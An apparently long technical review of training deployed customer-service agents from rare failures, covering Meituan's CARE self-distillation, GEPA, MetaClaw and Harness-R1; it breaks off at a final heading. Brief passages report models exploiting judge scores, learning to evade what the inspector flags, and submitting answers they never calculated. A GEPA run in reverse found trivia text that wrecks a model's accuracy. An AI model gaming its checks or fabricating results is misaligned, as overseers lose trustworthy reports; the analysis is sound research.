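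Meituan wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which was already serving these customers, with a cheaper model of its own. It fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, on about 15,000 past conversations from the existing system. Fine-tuning raised the share of simulated cases the model passed from 79.0% to 93.0%. But inspection confirmed failures in 6.42% of the fine-tuned model's simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% for the original Gemma model and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Imitation had taught the model the procedures but not how to avoid its own errors. Meituan then ran five rounds of training, each on failures from the version in service.

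### Confirming a failure and finding its cause

An external frontier model continuously inspects the agent's live conversations, so the agent never judges itself. The inspector receives the dialogue, tool results, order records and business rules. It does not receive the replying model's identity or any earlier ratings of the replies, because it could rely on these instead of judging the behaviour.

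Close inspection takes a lot of work, so a screening step first scores every conversation for signs of trouble. Most of the conversations selected for inspection are suspicious or borderline, but some are low-scoring or unusual, so that the system can find kinds of failure the screener does not yet recognize. An analyst model then writes a record that ties each conclusion to evidence, and a separate reviewer challenges it. A conversation counts as a confirmed bad case only if the reviewer agrees and the record is complete. Doubtful cases count as neither good nor bad, so the measured failure rate is a lower bound as long as the confirmations are correct.

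The next step, failure attribution, identifies what caused the failure. The fault may lie with the model, the business rules or prompt, a tool or other part of the harness, the inspector, or the infrastructure. Where possible, the system replays the conversation and changes one of these at a time. Only the model's own errors become training data, because training on other failures could teach the model to work around a broken tool that an engineer should fix.

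For each model error, CARE cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, because a better reply there would have led to a different conversation. If a tool caused the first fault, the case goes to the tool's owner, even if the model made mistakes later.

A frontier model, GPT-5.6-Sol, also writes the smallest acceptable correction to that one decision. Its input includes how the conversation ended, but the correction may use only information available to the agent at the time. Suppose a status tool had reported only that the courier had not picked up the food, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing it. The correction may remove the unsupported claim, but it may not add the order's true status if that became available only later. An independent verifier then checks that the agent's model was at fault, that the correction fixes the problem, and that it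 follows the business rules in force at the time.

### A customer with the wrong order

In one case from the report's appendix, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order that was never confirmed. The agent asked which order was meant, and the customer named the merchant. The agent then looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier, and reported that it had no refund request. When the customer objected that the new order was for desserts from the first merchant, the agent acknowledged this but showed a confirmation card for the old order again. The customer confirmed the card, and the conversation ended with a transfer to staff, without anyone having checked the right order.

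The inspection took 18.5 minutes and confirmed a failure in which the first error was the wrong lookup. The cause was less clear, because the tool that identifies the customer's order had also returned the old one. Jiang and colleagues do not settle whether the tool or the model caused the error. Engineers should repair the tool if it was the cause, but if the model was, a correction could have it ask the customer to choose the order from the named merchant. The correction could not mention desserts, because the customer had not mentioned them yet.

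Another conversation from the same day looked just as bad. The customer was frustrated about a missing refund, and the agent showed an order from the wrong merchant and never gave the refund's status. But the lookup tool had returned no order number, and the business rules then allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order. The analysis failed its first review, and in a second review the agent's behavior was judged correct. Training on this conversation as a failure would have taught the model to break a rule.

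### Learning from a better-informed copy

CARE uses the corrections for self-distillation, which OpenClaw-RL also used to learn from hints in users' replies. The model, called the student, reads the conversation up to the failure and writes a new reply. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, reads the same conversation along with the diagnosis, the original mistake and the correction. It writes nothing itself, but at every position in the student's reply it calculates how likely each next token should be. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimizing

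$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\max\left(0,\ \sum_{v \in S_t} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}\right)$$

Here *p* is the student's probability for token *v* at position *t*, *q* is the teacher's, *S* is the set of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and *N* is the number of tokens in the batch. Because the inner sum leaves out all other tokens, it can fall below zero. The floor at zero stops training from pushing the sum lower, which would only make the student put more probability on those 32 tokens.

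Suppose the refund agent is about to enter an account number and, for simplicity, each account is a single token. The student assigns 90% probability to the account in the customer's message and 10% to the one on the order. The teacher, which has information about the earlier loss, assigns them 5% and 95%. This position contributes about 2.0 to the sum, while a polite opening to which both models assign the same probabilities contributes nothing. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, shows that the update to each token's score, before conversion to a probability, is proportional to the gap between *p* and *q*. Training therefore changes the choice of account and largely leaves the rest of the reply alone, whereas GRPO would penalize every token in a failed rollout.

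Self-distillation also does not need a group with both successes and failures. The final round used each of 280 corrections three times, for a total of 840 sampled replies and 210 updates on 16 GPUs.

Jiang and colleagues limited near-duplicates so that common mistakes would not dominate such a small set, typically keeping at most two corrections for the same kind of repeated request for staff. They also kept failures that occurred before the business rules changed, and paired each one with the rules that applied at the time. This should teach the model to follow whatever rules it receives, but they have not yet tested whether it does.

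### Testing and releasing a version

Each new version of the agent is tested on 559 simulated cases, which a program generates from the current business rules. In one kind of case, the system records an order as delivered but the customer has not received it. The agent can see this record only by looking the order up, and the simulated customer gets the information only if the agent mentions it. A separate program tracks orders and payments, so a refund exists only if the agent issued it, regardless of what it told the customer. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and leave the order in the right final state.

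The inspection procedure then looks for bad cases in the same simulated conversations. With *A* for the percentage of cases passed and *R* for the percentage with a confirmed failure, the combined score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[A + (100 - R)\right]$$

A new version must score at least as high as the one in service. It then serves some real customers while GPT-5.4 serves others, and a person decides whether to release it. The rule sets no numerical threshold for this live comparison.

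The combined score works for failures that occur in several percent of conversations, but it would be almost useless for the refund agent. Eliminating every $20,000 error would raise *S* by only about 0.01 points, even if each error counted in both halves of the score. One extra failed case out of 559, even a minor one, would lower it by 0.09 points. The retailer would need a separate test for serious errors.

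### Five rounds of training

The table compares GPT-5.4 with all six versions of Meituan's model. V0 is the only version trained purely by imitation. The last column compares each version's satisfaction (the share of ratings that were four or five stars) with GPT-5.4's over the same period.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
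|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | n/a |
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

Confirmed bad cases fell by 69% overall, but almost all of the improvement came in the first and last rounds. The three middle rounds lowered the rate by only 0.24 points in total, and the second raised it. The last round cut bad cases from 23 to 11, though with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the final rate is wide, from about 1.1% to 3.5%. That round also reduced the number of simulated cases passed by about six, and the final version still passed fewer than GPT-5.4.

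At first, the simulated tests did not predict live results well. V1 had fewer bad cases than GPT-5.4 but did worse with customers than V0 had, trailing by eight points. The last two versions matched GPT-5.4, with small leads that were not statistically significant. In the final period, the model trailed by 3.29 points on refunds and compensation, the work closest to the refund agent's, although this is based on few ratings. Matching GPT-5.4 was still valuable to Meituan because fully replacing it would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%, excluding the cost of research and extra operations staff.

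Training may not explain the whole trend, because engineers also changed the harness between versions. These changes applied to GPT-5.4 as well, so they don't distort the live comparisons within each period.

Another weakness of the bad-case rate is that the same inspection procedure selects failures for training and grades the result, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what the inspection flags rather than to make fewer real mistakes. Jiang and colleagues kept the training and test conversations separate, which prevents the model from memorizing test cases but does not solve this problem. The final round's improvement would be more convincing if people who didn't know which model version they were judging had confirmed it.

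### Other ways to use the same corrections

The strongest evidence for self-distillation in CARE comes from an experiment comparing three training methods. Each started from V4 and used the same 280 corrections and training budget.

| Training method | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training (V4) | 95.17% | 4.11% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Failed before the full test | n/a |
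| Direct preference optimization | 15.1% | 1.88% |
| Self-distillation (V5) | 94.1% | 1.97% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model issue tool calls without stopping, and the attempt ended after a check on one case. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made the model hand customers to staff in the first turn. DPO had the lowest bad-case rate of the three because these early handoffs left the agent few decisions to get wrong. Lambert's warning that DPO can shift probability to responses outside the training data seems to apply here.

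Jiang and colleagues blame the small amount of data. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of a correction written by another model, and 280 examples do little to keep the rest of its behaviour from changing. Self-distillation trains the model to match its own distribution, changed mainly where the diagnosis matters. Fine-tuning had worked well in the first stage, with about 50 times as much data.

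This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that fine-tuning must fail on 280 examples. All three methods updated every weight, and Jiang and colleagues do not report trying gentler settings for the two that failed. Lowering the learning rate, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, or mixing ordinary conversations in with the corrections might have prevented the collapse.

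They tried four versions of the self-distillation loss, and the one with the highest combined score became V5. The rate of confirmed bad cases ranged from 1.79% to 2.87%, clearly below V4's 4.11% in every version, so the improvement in bad cases does not depend on one lucky setting. Choosing the best of four on the same test probably makes the published result look slightly better than it is. All four versions passed fewer simulated cases than V4.

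#### Why Meituan did not use outcome rewards

Jiang and colleagues did not compare CARE with GRPO because, they argue, no available reward measures what Meituan wants. Most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be reacting to a late courier or the food. Customers also can't rate replies that the model writes during replay. Rewards that a program can calculate, such as whether a tool call is valid, may have little to do with customer satisfaction. If a judge model scores the replies instead, the model being trained can learn to exploit those scores.

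These are good reasons not to train on satisfaction, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave out GRPO altogether. Meituan's simulator already checks whether the agent reached the right outcome, and that check could have supplied a reward. A reward makes even more sense for the refund agent, because the order record can show whether a payment went to the right account. Replaying incidents with GRPO therefore remains a serious alternative, and CARE provides no evidence that self-distillation would beat it.

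### Evidence from other studies

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues also compared the two methods, with mixed results, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). On programming problems, where the teacher saw error messages and failed tests, self-distillation solved 48.8% of LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On a tool-use test without such feedback, the teacher saw a successful attempt instead. Self-distillation scored slightly higher than GRPO with one model (68.5% against 67.7%) and lower with another (62.1% against 65.0%).

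*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) supports Meituan's explanation for the collapse of fine-tuning. A model that solved 42% of tool-use examples solved all of them when given a demonstration for each. With the demonstrations, it stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned one did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. A model trained on three skills in turn kept the earlier skills under self-distillation but lost much of them under fine-tuning.

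Cursor uses a similar approach for its coding agent. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the turn where the agent went wrong, such as a list of available tools when the agent called one that does not exist. Self-distillation then changes the model's behaviour at that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout. Cursor gives no separate result for the hints, so its experience shows that the method is practical at scale but not how much it helps.

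#### Copying confidence without the information

The most worrying results come from agents that work over many turns. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on AppWorld, where agents write code to do tasks in simulated apps.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Self-distillation | Hints during practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% | 31.6% |
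| Gemma4-E4B | 14.6% | 33.9% | 0.7% | 38.6% |

The figures are the shares of standard test tasks completed. Self-distillation made both models worse than before training. In one example, the teacher had an instruction naming the right data source and finished the task in two turns. The student, which didn't have that instruction, learned to finish just as quickly, but it used the wrong source and submitted an answer it had never calculated.

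*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) found a similar problem in reasoning models, which began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in their input. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell.

CARE may avoid this problem because each correction must follow from information the agent already had, and because training covers only one reply. A refund agent could learn to compare an account number with the order, since it can see both. It could not learn to recognize a fraudster the bank identified only a week later, and training it to act as though it could would probably lead to confident mistakes. This seems to me the most likely reason for the difference, though the models, tasks and length of training also differed, and no experiment has separated these causes.

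Su and colleagues made better use of the extra information by putting a short hint in the model's prompt when most rollouts of a task failed. They then ran the task again and trained on the results with ordinary GRPO. The retailer could try this on replayed incidents that its agent nearly always gets wrong, where a hint would produce the successes that GRPO needs to compare with the failures.

#### Whether the diagnosis does the teaching

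Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ask whether the teacher's extra information causes the improvement. They gave teachers worked solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions helped the teachers solve hard problems, but the teachers recognized only 13.0% to 25.5% of faulty partial answers. The largest gains came when the teacher could reason at length before answering and the student could not. In that setting, a teacher without the solution often taught as well as a teacher with it, or better. For the model with 4 billion weights, it did better by 15.2 percentage points.

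CARE gives its teacher the location of the error, which removes some of the difficulty. Its teacher and student start as the same model, so without extra text they would make the same predictions for every token and the student would have nothing to learn. But any extra text, even a general reminder to be careful, could change the teacher's behaviour. A useful control would give the teacher such a reminder, or the diagnosis from an unrelated conversation. Without that control, we can't tell how much of V5's improvement came from the specific diagnoses. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) gives some reason to think the content matters, since agents improved only modestly when their teachers were given just the environment's response to an action.

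#### Forgetting over successive rounds

Repeated self-distillation can also damage earlier skills. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Self-distillation with a frozen teacher first raised mathematics accuracy from 32.71% to 56.42%, compared with 44.67% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, mathematics accuracy had fallen to 34.38%, and tool-use accuracy was 9.93%, down from 48.90% before any training. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

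Meituan's rounds all concern the same job, so they should conflict less. CARE also freezes the teacher during each round and replaces it before the next, similar to the most stable arrangement Wang and colleagues tested in a single subject. But Meituan tests only against current business rules and could miss the loss of a skill that its 559 cases don't cover.

### Finding the first wrong step automatically

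CARE's corrections depend on accurate attribution, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how often its attributions are correct. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Self-distillation at a single decision requires that exact step, which is harder to identify than the responsible agent in systems with several agents, because the same agent may act many times.

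The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even frontier models do this poorly. *FALAT* (2026) traces how later steps depend on earlier ones. On the harder, hand-crafted cases in the Who&When benchmark, it found the right step 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method. At that accuracy, about seven of the retailer's ten monthly corrections would target the wrong step.

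Meituan's inspectors probably do better, because they have order records and detailed business rules, and they set aside cases without a clear first error. Human labels aren't a perfect remedy either, since they are expensive and often ambiguous (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). But the expense matters less when failures are rare. A retailer that loses $20,000 in an incident can afford several hours of an employee's time to find the cause. Ten such investigations a month would also give an auditor a readable record of each correction.

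### From failures in every fifty conversations to one in 10,000

Rarity also makes failures harder to identify before anyone investigates them. Suppose an inspector finds every serious error but also wrongly confirms a failure in 0.1% of good conversations. If 4% of conversations fail, about 98% of its confirmations are correct. At the refund agent's failure rate, it would report about 100 false failures a month alongside ten real ones. The retailer should therefore find wrong payments by checking payments against its accounts, and use a language model mainly to help explain the errors.

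Collecting enough examples would also take the retailer much longer. If live conversations failed as often as V4's simulated ones, Meituan would find 280 failures in about 6,800 conversations. The retailer would need 2.8 million conversations, or 28 months of traffic, to find as many. Jiang and colleagues did not test training on ten corrections, and their method might be unstable or ineffective with so few.

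The retailer could add cases where staff stopped a wrong payment before it went out, and cheaper mistakes with the same cause. If an investigation confirms the shared cause, these cases would let the agent practice the right decision without another $20,000 loss.

Self-distillation would not remove the slowdown as errors become rarer. If *p* is the student's probability of choosing the wrong account in a replayed conversation and *q* is the teacher's, both small, an update changes the error rate by roughly

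$$\Delta p \approx -\eta\,p\,(p-q)$$

where η again stands for fixed settings. While *q* is much smaller than *p*, progress slows with the square of *p*, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The advantage is that the student doesn't have to make the error for training to correct it. Whenever its reply reaches the choice of account, the loss compares the probabilities of both options. Progress stops when *p* reaches *q*, so if the teacher would still choose the wrong account once in 1,000 replays despite having read the diagnosis, the student has no reason to become safer than that. The retailer can measure *q* before training by putting the diagnosis in the prompt and replaying the conversation.

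## Correcting instructions and surrounding code instead of model weights

If an agent stops making a mistake once its prompt includes the diagnosis, the operator may not need to train it. The correction can stay in the harness, as it did when Meituan's engineers repaired faulty tools and business rules under CARE. Several methods now have a language model make these repairs. The model reads a failed rollout, writes down what went wrong, and edits a prompt, a stored rule, a tool or the code around the agent.

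Suppose the refund agent paid the wrong person because it took an account number from the customer's message. Developers could add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to compare the account with the order before paying. They could also add a few lines of code that block any payment to an account that is not on the order. The code would stop the payment even if the model ignored the prompt.

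### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method for improving the prompts of any system built from language-model calls. The developer supplies training tasks, validation tasks and a scoring program that returns text as well as a number, such as an error message or a list of documents the system failed to find. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a pool containing only the original prompt and repeats five steps:

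1. It picks a prompt from the pool.
2. It runs the system on three training tasks and records the reasoning, tool calls, scores and feedback.
3. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call the reading "reflection" and the revision "mutation".
4. It runs the revised prompt on the same three tasks and discards it if the score does not rise.
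5. If the score does rise, it adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on every validation task.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA records which prompts have scored highest so far on each validation task. It ignores prompts that others make redundant and draws one of the rest, favouring those that are best on many tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in use because it is the only one that solves a certain task. On four benchmarks, this selection method raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average.

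This could suit rare failures. If the retailer included a past incident in the validation tasks and only one prompt handled it, GEPA would keep building on that prompt. But GEPA picks the final prompt by average score, so the retailer would have to give incidents extra weight in that choice or lose the prompt.

### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each benchmark.

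| Benchmark | Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | Follow exact instructions about the form of an answer | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without revealing personal data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
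| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve mathematics problems | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA scores about 6 percentage points higher than GRPO on average, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. Most of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search for documents. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages only 0.65 points, and GRPO scores clearly higher on AIME. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO was a weak baseline there because it finished below the original model. GEPA's full budgets averaged about 3,900 rollouts, a sixth of GRPO's.

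GRPO trained a small set of added weights in these runs, which might have limited its performance. But Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap on a version of HoVer when GRPO updated every weight.

None of these benchmarks tests rare failures. The original model scored between 27% and 81%, so a sample of three tasks usually included something for GEPA to correct. Three ordinary refund conversations would contain a serious error about 0.03% of the time. If all three succeed, no revision can raise their score, so GEPA rejects any it writes. A validation set of 300 conversations, the size used for HotpotQA, would hardly ever contain a serious error either.

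Replaying incidents helps with GEPA as it does with GRPO. If the agent repeats an error in 30% of replays, about 66% of three-rollout batches will contain at least one failure. GEPA also doesn't need a success in the same batch, because the reflecting model can learn from one failed rollout and an investigator's note about it. But three replays are a weak test of an edit, since one with no effect would still beat the original by luck about a third of the time. The retailer should replay each incident many more times before accepting a change.

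### Written rules first, weight updates later

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines written instructions with reinforcement learning in deployed agents. When failures accumulate, a language model turns them into short instructions and adds these to a library. The agent's prompt for each new task includes the most relevant ones. New instructions take effect immediately, but weight updates wait until the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting, because loading new weights briefly interrupts the service.

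Updating an agent's instructions while also training its weights can make old training data misleading. If the agent overwrites a file without making a backup, the system might add a rule that requires one. Training on the earlier rollout would then penalize the model for a mistake that the rule may already have fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels each rollout with the version of the rule library used to produce it, and deletes older rollouts from the training data whenever the rules change.

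This precaution makes sense when failures are common, but it would make the refund agent discard a lot of data. If each of its ten monthly incidents led to a new rule, the agent would have to restart data collection about every 10,000 conversations. MetaClaw's published algorithm also sends failed rollouts to the rule writer and trains the weights only on the rest. A model that scores individual steps can still find differences among the remaining rollouts, but a pass/fail reward would give them all the same score, leaving GRPO with no training signal. The retailer would do better to replay old incidents under the new rules, which provides current data without another loss.

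Xia and colleagues tested the system on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Part I has long file-editing tasks, and Part II has more tasks that require set formats. The table gives the results for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Completion is the share of file tasks that passed every automated check.

| Version | Part I accuracy | Part I completion | Part II accuracy | Part II completion |
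|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Rules and weight training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Rules nearly doubled completion in Part II, where the model often lacked a convention that one sentence could supply. In Part I, they improved individual answers, but the number of fully correct tasks did not rise until weight training was added. No version used weight training alone, so the experiment can't show whether the rules still helped after that. Xia and colleagues caution that they wrote the tasks themselves and that gains of this size may not carry over to real users.

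### Training a model to edit the harness

GEPA and MetaClaw rely on an existing language model to propose good edits, whereas *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) trains the model that proposes them. This 9-billion-parameter model reads a batch of failures and writes code to run at four points: at the start of a task, before the agent decides, before its action takes effect, and after the result comes back. Code at the third point can block an action or, in some environments, replace it.

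The agent itself stays frozen. After each edit, it repeats all *n* tasks in the batch, including those that had gone well, and the editor's reward is the average change:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i^{\text{after}} - R_i^{\text{before}}\right)$$

where *R* is the agent's reward on task *i*. An edit that fixes one task and breaks two therefore scores below zero. The editor first learned from 877 examples that GPT-5.5 had written and that had passed a rerun. It then trained with GRPO, which compared eight candidate edits for each batch of failures.

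The benchmarks were WebShop (buying a product that fits a description), ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and DBBench (querying and changing databases).

| Version of the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | DBBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 31.2% | 40.6% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Edited harness | 42.2% | 53.2% | 65.3% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 42.6% | 71.2% | 63.7% | 59.2% |
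| Fine-tuned weights and edited harness | 43.0% | 84.0% | 65.7% | 64.2% |

The frozen agent's 9.3-point gain was measured by rerunning the same tasks whose failures the editor had read, which would overstate the benefit if the edits fitted only those tasks. In a separate test, the editor read ten failures from each benchmark and wrote one edit per benchmark. Success on the remaining 1,270 tasks rose by 8.9 points, which suggests that the edits also help on tasks the editor has not seen.

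The retailer also collects ten failures a month, so this is the most encouraging result here for the refund agent. But the original agent failed more than half the time on average, so its ten failures probably represented problems that came up often in the other tasks. Ten refund errors with ten different causes would be much less useful to an editor.

One of the WebShop edits closely resembles a safeguard against wrong payments. The agent kept pressing "Buy Now" before choosing a required colour or size, so the editor added code that blocked the purchase and prompted the agent to choose first. Full successes in that batch of ten rose from two to five, and the two tasks that had already succeeded still did. When Shao and colleagues switched off the code that runs before an action takes effect, average success fell by 3.9 points. It fell by only 0.6 points when they switched off the hints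 given before each decision.

The retailer could write a check like this by hand, and for a single known error it probably should. A trained editor would be more useful when failures are many and varied. Its training batches would need to mix replayed incidents with similar ordinary refunds, and its reward would need to measure losses in dollars. If the reward counted only successful conversations, an edit that prevented one $20,000 error but blocked two harmless refunds would lower it.

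### Updating prompts and weights in turn

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, May 2026) alternates GEPA with reinforcement learning. GEPA first finds four or eight good prompts for the current model. Reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights six times, with each task's group of rollouts divided equally among the prompts. After that, GEPA revises the prompts for the updated model and the cycle repeats.

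The combined method matched the best accuracy of weight training alone in a third of the steps on two tasks, predicting the output of programs and a hard version of HoVer. On mathematics, it needed 1.4 times fewer steps. It also changed the model less for the same accuracy, which seems to have preserved the model's ability to learn. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model's accuracy on the hard HoVer tasks fell to nearly zero when it began training on them, whereas a model trained with the combined method learned them about as well as a fresh one. Preserving this ability should matter to an operator who expects to retrain the same agent many times.

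Tiwari and colleagues also tested a puzzle that the model almost never solved, finding a path between two points in a network. Training the weights alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. The combined method began to improve at around step 50, because the written feedback showed where each attempted path broke. A few better prompts then produced enough successes for reinforcement learning to learn from.

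Every failed path in the puzzle came with an explanation, but the refund agent's ordinary conversations almost never contain a serious error to explain. Alternating the two methods could make better use of replayed incidents, but it would not find new ones.

### Whether written changes are easier to audit

A written change is easier to audit than a change to model weights. The retailer can show an auditor the wording, the date and the incident that led to the change, and can restore the old version within minutes. It also matters little if the model that proposed the change is opaque, since the auditor can judge the change without knowing how the model arrived at it.

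Reading a change does not reliably reveal its effect, however. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics when added to a prompt, without altering the existing instructions. The search produced a few sentences of trivia, including the fact that honey never spoils. Adding them reduced accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A reviewer would probably have found the trivia pointless but harmless. Ordinary edits should rarely do this much damage, since the researchers were searching for it, but an auditor should still ask for test results as well as the text.

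Edits that seem sensible often do harm too. When Shao and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to edit the ALFWorld harness, it produced 39 valid patches. Of these, 21 lowered success in their batch, 12 raised it and 6 made no difference. Overall success fell from 41.6% to 35.4%.

Reverting a prompt is also harder once training has adapted the weights to it. On the hard HoVer tasks, the model that Tiwari and colleagues trained scored 21.2% with its evolved prompt and 11.6% with the original one. Restoring an old prompt in such a system pairs it with weights it has never been deployed with. The retailer should therefore store each set of weights with the rules it was trained under, and restore them together.

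#### Rules that the model does not follow

MetaClaw describes a case where an instruction was present but not enough. The task was to add a record with four named fields to a log. A stored rule covered how to write the time, but Kimi-K2.5 still left out the list of changes, even though the task required it. After weight training, it included all four fields. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with the results for Part I, where rules alone left completion at 2.0%.

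For an auditor, a rule in the prompt is weak evidence that the agent obeys it. Replaying an incident with the rule in place is a useful check, but 50 replays without an error can't rule out an error rate of several percent, which is far too high when a mistake costs $20,000. A block in the code is easier to defend, as long as it covers every way money can leave.

#### Rules that pile up or fade away

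MetaClaw only ever adds to its library. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) warns that once a library grows beyond hundreds of files, near-duplicates make it harder to retrieve the right file, and the agent may receive conflicting instructions. Stored procedures also go out of date when the tools they describe change.

The usual remedies can be dangerous when failures are rare. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) deletes any stored skill that the agent has not selected for five consecutive iterations. If the retailer applied this test after each conversation, it would almost certainly delete a rule for a one-in-10,000 situation on the day the rule was added. The robot-design system in *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) creates a new skill only for a pattern that recurs, which keeps one-off cases out of the library. For the retailer, waiting for a recurrence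 would mean losing another $20,000. IBM's *ALTK Evolve* evaluates candidate rules by impact and confidence as well as frequency, which is better as long as a high cost can outweigh a low count.

Asking a model to tidy the rules can also make them worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite human experts' instructions, with no test results to guide them. Each model then used its own rewritten version. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, success fell by an average of 7.1 points after one rewrite and 14.6 after thirty. On a set of medical calculations, thirty rewrites left the models less accurate than they were with no instructions (78.7% compared with 81.1%).

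To trace the losses, the researchers asked each model to write ten sets of instructions on the same topic without seeing the expert's. After thirty rewrites, the expert's instructions kept 84.2% of the points that appeared in all ten sets, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost points that the model would not have written itself recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench.

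A rule written after an unusual incident is likely to be this kind of point. A tidy-up would keep "Check customer details carefully" but might drop "never take a trade customer's account number from an email signature". Guo and colleagues found that marking such points in the original text, with a note asking the agent to include them in its plan, raised success by 4.8 points without rewording the instructions. The retailer could mark its incident rules the same way and require a person to approve any change to them.

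Good records make maintenance less risky. The traffic-simulation agent in *SimSkill* (2026) regularly checks its library for conflicts and outdated content, logs every change, and defers a repair when the evidence is too thin. But maintenance can take a lot of work. In the robotics project described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an agent developed its own skills over 123 rounds, and people had to make 113 repairs to the harness, about twice the number of skill changes the project accepted. Misfiled notes in the agent's memory also stopped it from proposing useful ideas again.

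#### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

One incident can support many rules. After a wrong payment, the retailer could block that account number, require a check for every new account, or send all trade refunds to staff. The first would prevent almost nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that rules too close to one case work like memories of it, while overly abstract ones lose their practical value. Many also lack clear conditions for when they apply.

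A broad rule can cost more than the error it prevents. If the agent saves $5 on each refund it settles without staff, referring 1,000 conversations a month to them costs $5,000, which is worth paying to avoid $200,000 of losses. Referring 40,000 would cost as much as the losses. The worst Gemini patch that Shao and colleagues examined was also too broad. It forced the agent to put down the first object in tasks that required collecting two, and success in that batch fell from seven out of ten to none.

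*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated trading tasks and a model with fixed weights to measure how well such lessons carry over to new tasks. On similar new tasks, an agent whose memory stored lessons from single pieces of evidence scored 0.46 points lower than an agent with no memory. The best method, which developed reusable skills, scored 1.60 points higher than the agent with no memory, but its lead shrank to 0.54 when the researchers also changed how the market information looked or how other traders behaved.

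When the market's underlying pattern reversed, the single-evidence memory had the largest average improvement after two new examples. This is plausible because one case can change such a memory, so it drops outdated lessons as quickly as it picks up bad ones. But Lin and colleagues conclude that no method adapted reliably. A retailer that changes its refund policy should therefore search its rule library for anything based on the old policy rather than rely on the agent to adapt.

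### When weight training still wins

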